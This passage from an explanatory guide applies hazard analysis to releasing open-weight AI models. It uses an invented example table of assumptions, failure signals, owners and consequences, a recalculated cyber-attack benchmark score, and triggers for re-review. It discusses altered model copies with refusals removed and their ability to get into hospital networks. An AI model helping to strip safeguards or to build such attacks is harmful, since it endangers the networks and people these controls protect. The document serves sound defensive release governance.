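Lambert later conceded that the claim about Mythos should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. Anthropic's warning in April that the fallout from the spread of such models "could be severe" was also too vague. Neither prediction specified a date or an amount of damage that would have counted against it.

"Misuse will remain limited" is too vague to check, so a board that writes it in its release record will have the same argument a year later. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas recommend deriving warning signs from the assumptions behind the hazard analysis, because a control can stop working when an assumption it depends on stops being true. In the example release, whose details are all invented, each assumption has a warning sign, an owner and a consequence.

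| Assumption | Signal that it has failed | Owner | Consequence for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better attacks will add no more than 5 points to the altered model's cyber score within a year | An outside team gets more than 49% on the same test | Head of safety | The board replaces the 5 points with the measured gain |
| Altered copies can't enter repaired hospital networks that other open-weight models can't | A quarterly test with the most capable public copy gets into one | Head of safety | The weights stay private until hospitals have made new repairs |
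| 80% of known product makers install a security fix within 14 days | Fewer than 40 of 50 firms run the fixed version on day 15 | Release manager | The hosted trial doubles in length, because more flaws will be permanent |
| The platform removes copies without refusals within 24 hours of a report | Any of ten timed reports takes longer | Release manager | The board stops counting the platform as a control |
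| Firms that give the model write access keep backups | Two firms report changes they couldn't reverse | Head of developer tools | The official tools refuse write access until a test restore succeeds |

Suppose that after a year an outside team scores 53%, nine points more than the developer measured. With nine points in place of the five that the board allowed for better attacks, its sum becomes:

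44 + 4 + 9 = 57

That is over the board's limit of 55%, so by its own rule the board shouldn't have published. But two runs of 400 tasks can differ by about seven points by chance, so the team should repeat the test with more tasks before it settles on nine points. It should do this even if the larger number would be inconvenient for a model close to launch.

Each signal also needs a deadline. If the release manager hasn't contacted the 50 firms by day 15, the board should treat the assumption as unsupported. Otherwise, the assumption could stand because nobody checked it. People who may have to report bad news also need some protection from conflicting incentives. A release manager whose bonus depends on the next launch has a reason to choose 50 unusually diligent firms, so somebody else should draw the sample.

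### When to repeat the analysis

Some events should reopen the analysis immediately:

- The developer trains the model further, even on the same base. GLM-5.3's score for building attacks more than doubled in this way.
- Somebody does something with an altered copy that the team's specialists couldn't.
- Criminals use a similar hosted model for a kind of harm that isn't in the table of hazards.
- Another developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, which changes what the next release would add.
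- A control disappears, for example because a platform changes its rules or hospitals stop paying for repairs.

The team should also repeat the analysis on a schedule, since it may not hear about any of these developments. For hacking risks, four months is a sensible interval because it is the short end of AISI's estimated lag between hosted and downloadable models. By then, downloadable models may be able to do what only hosted ones could do at the last review.

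The team doesn't always have to redo the whole analysis. If the platform starts missing its 24-hour deadline, the team can look up which hazards the deadline helped control, find H1, and check whether anything else still controls it. A new kind of harm takes more work, because the team has to go back to the list of losses and may need to add people to the control structure.

The developer in the example plans to train its coding model further and publish the result in the spring. It should repeat the altered-copy tests before it announces a date, and the tests should cover building attacks as well as finding flaws.
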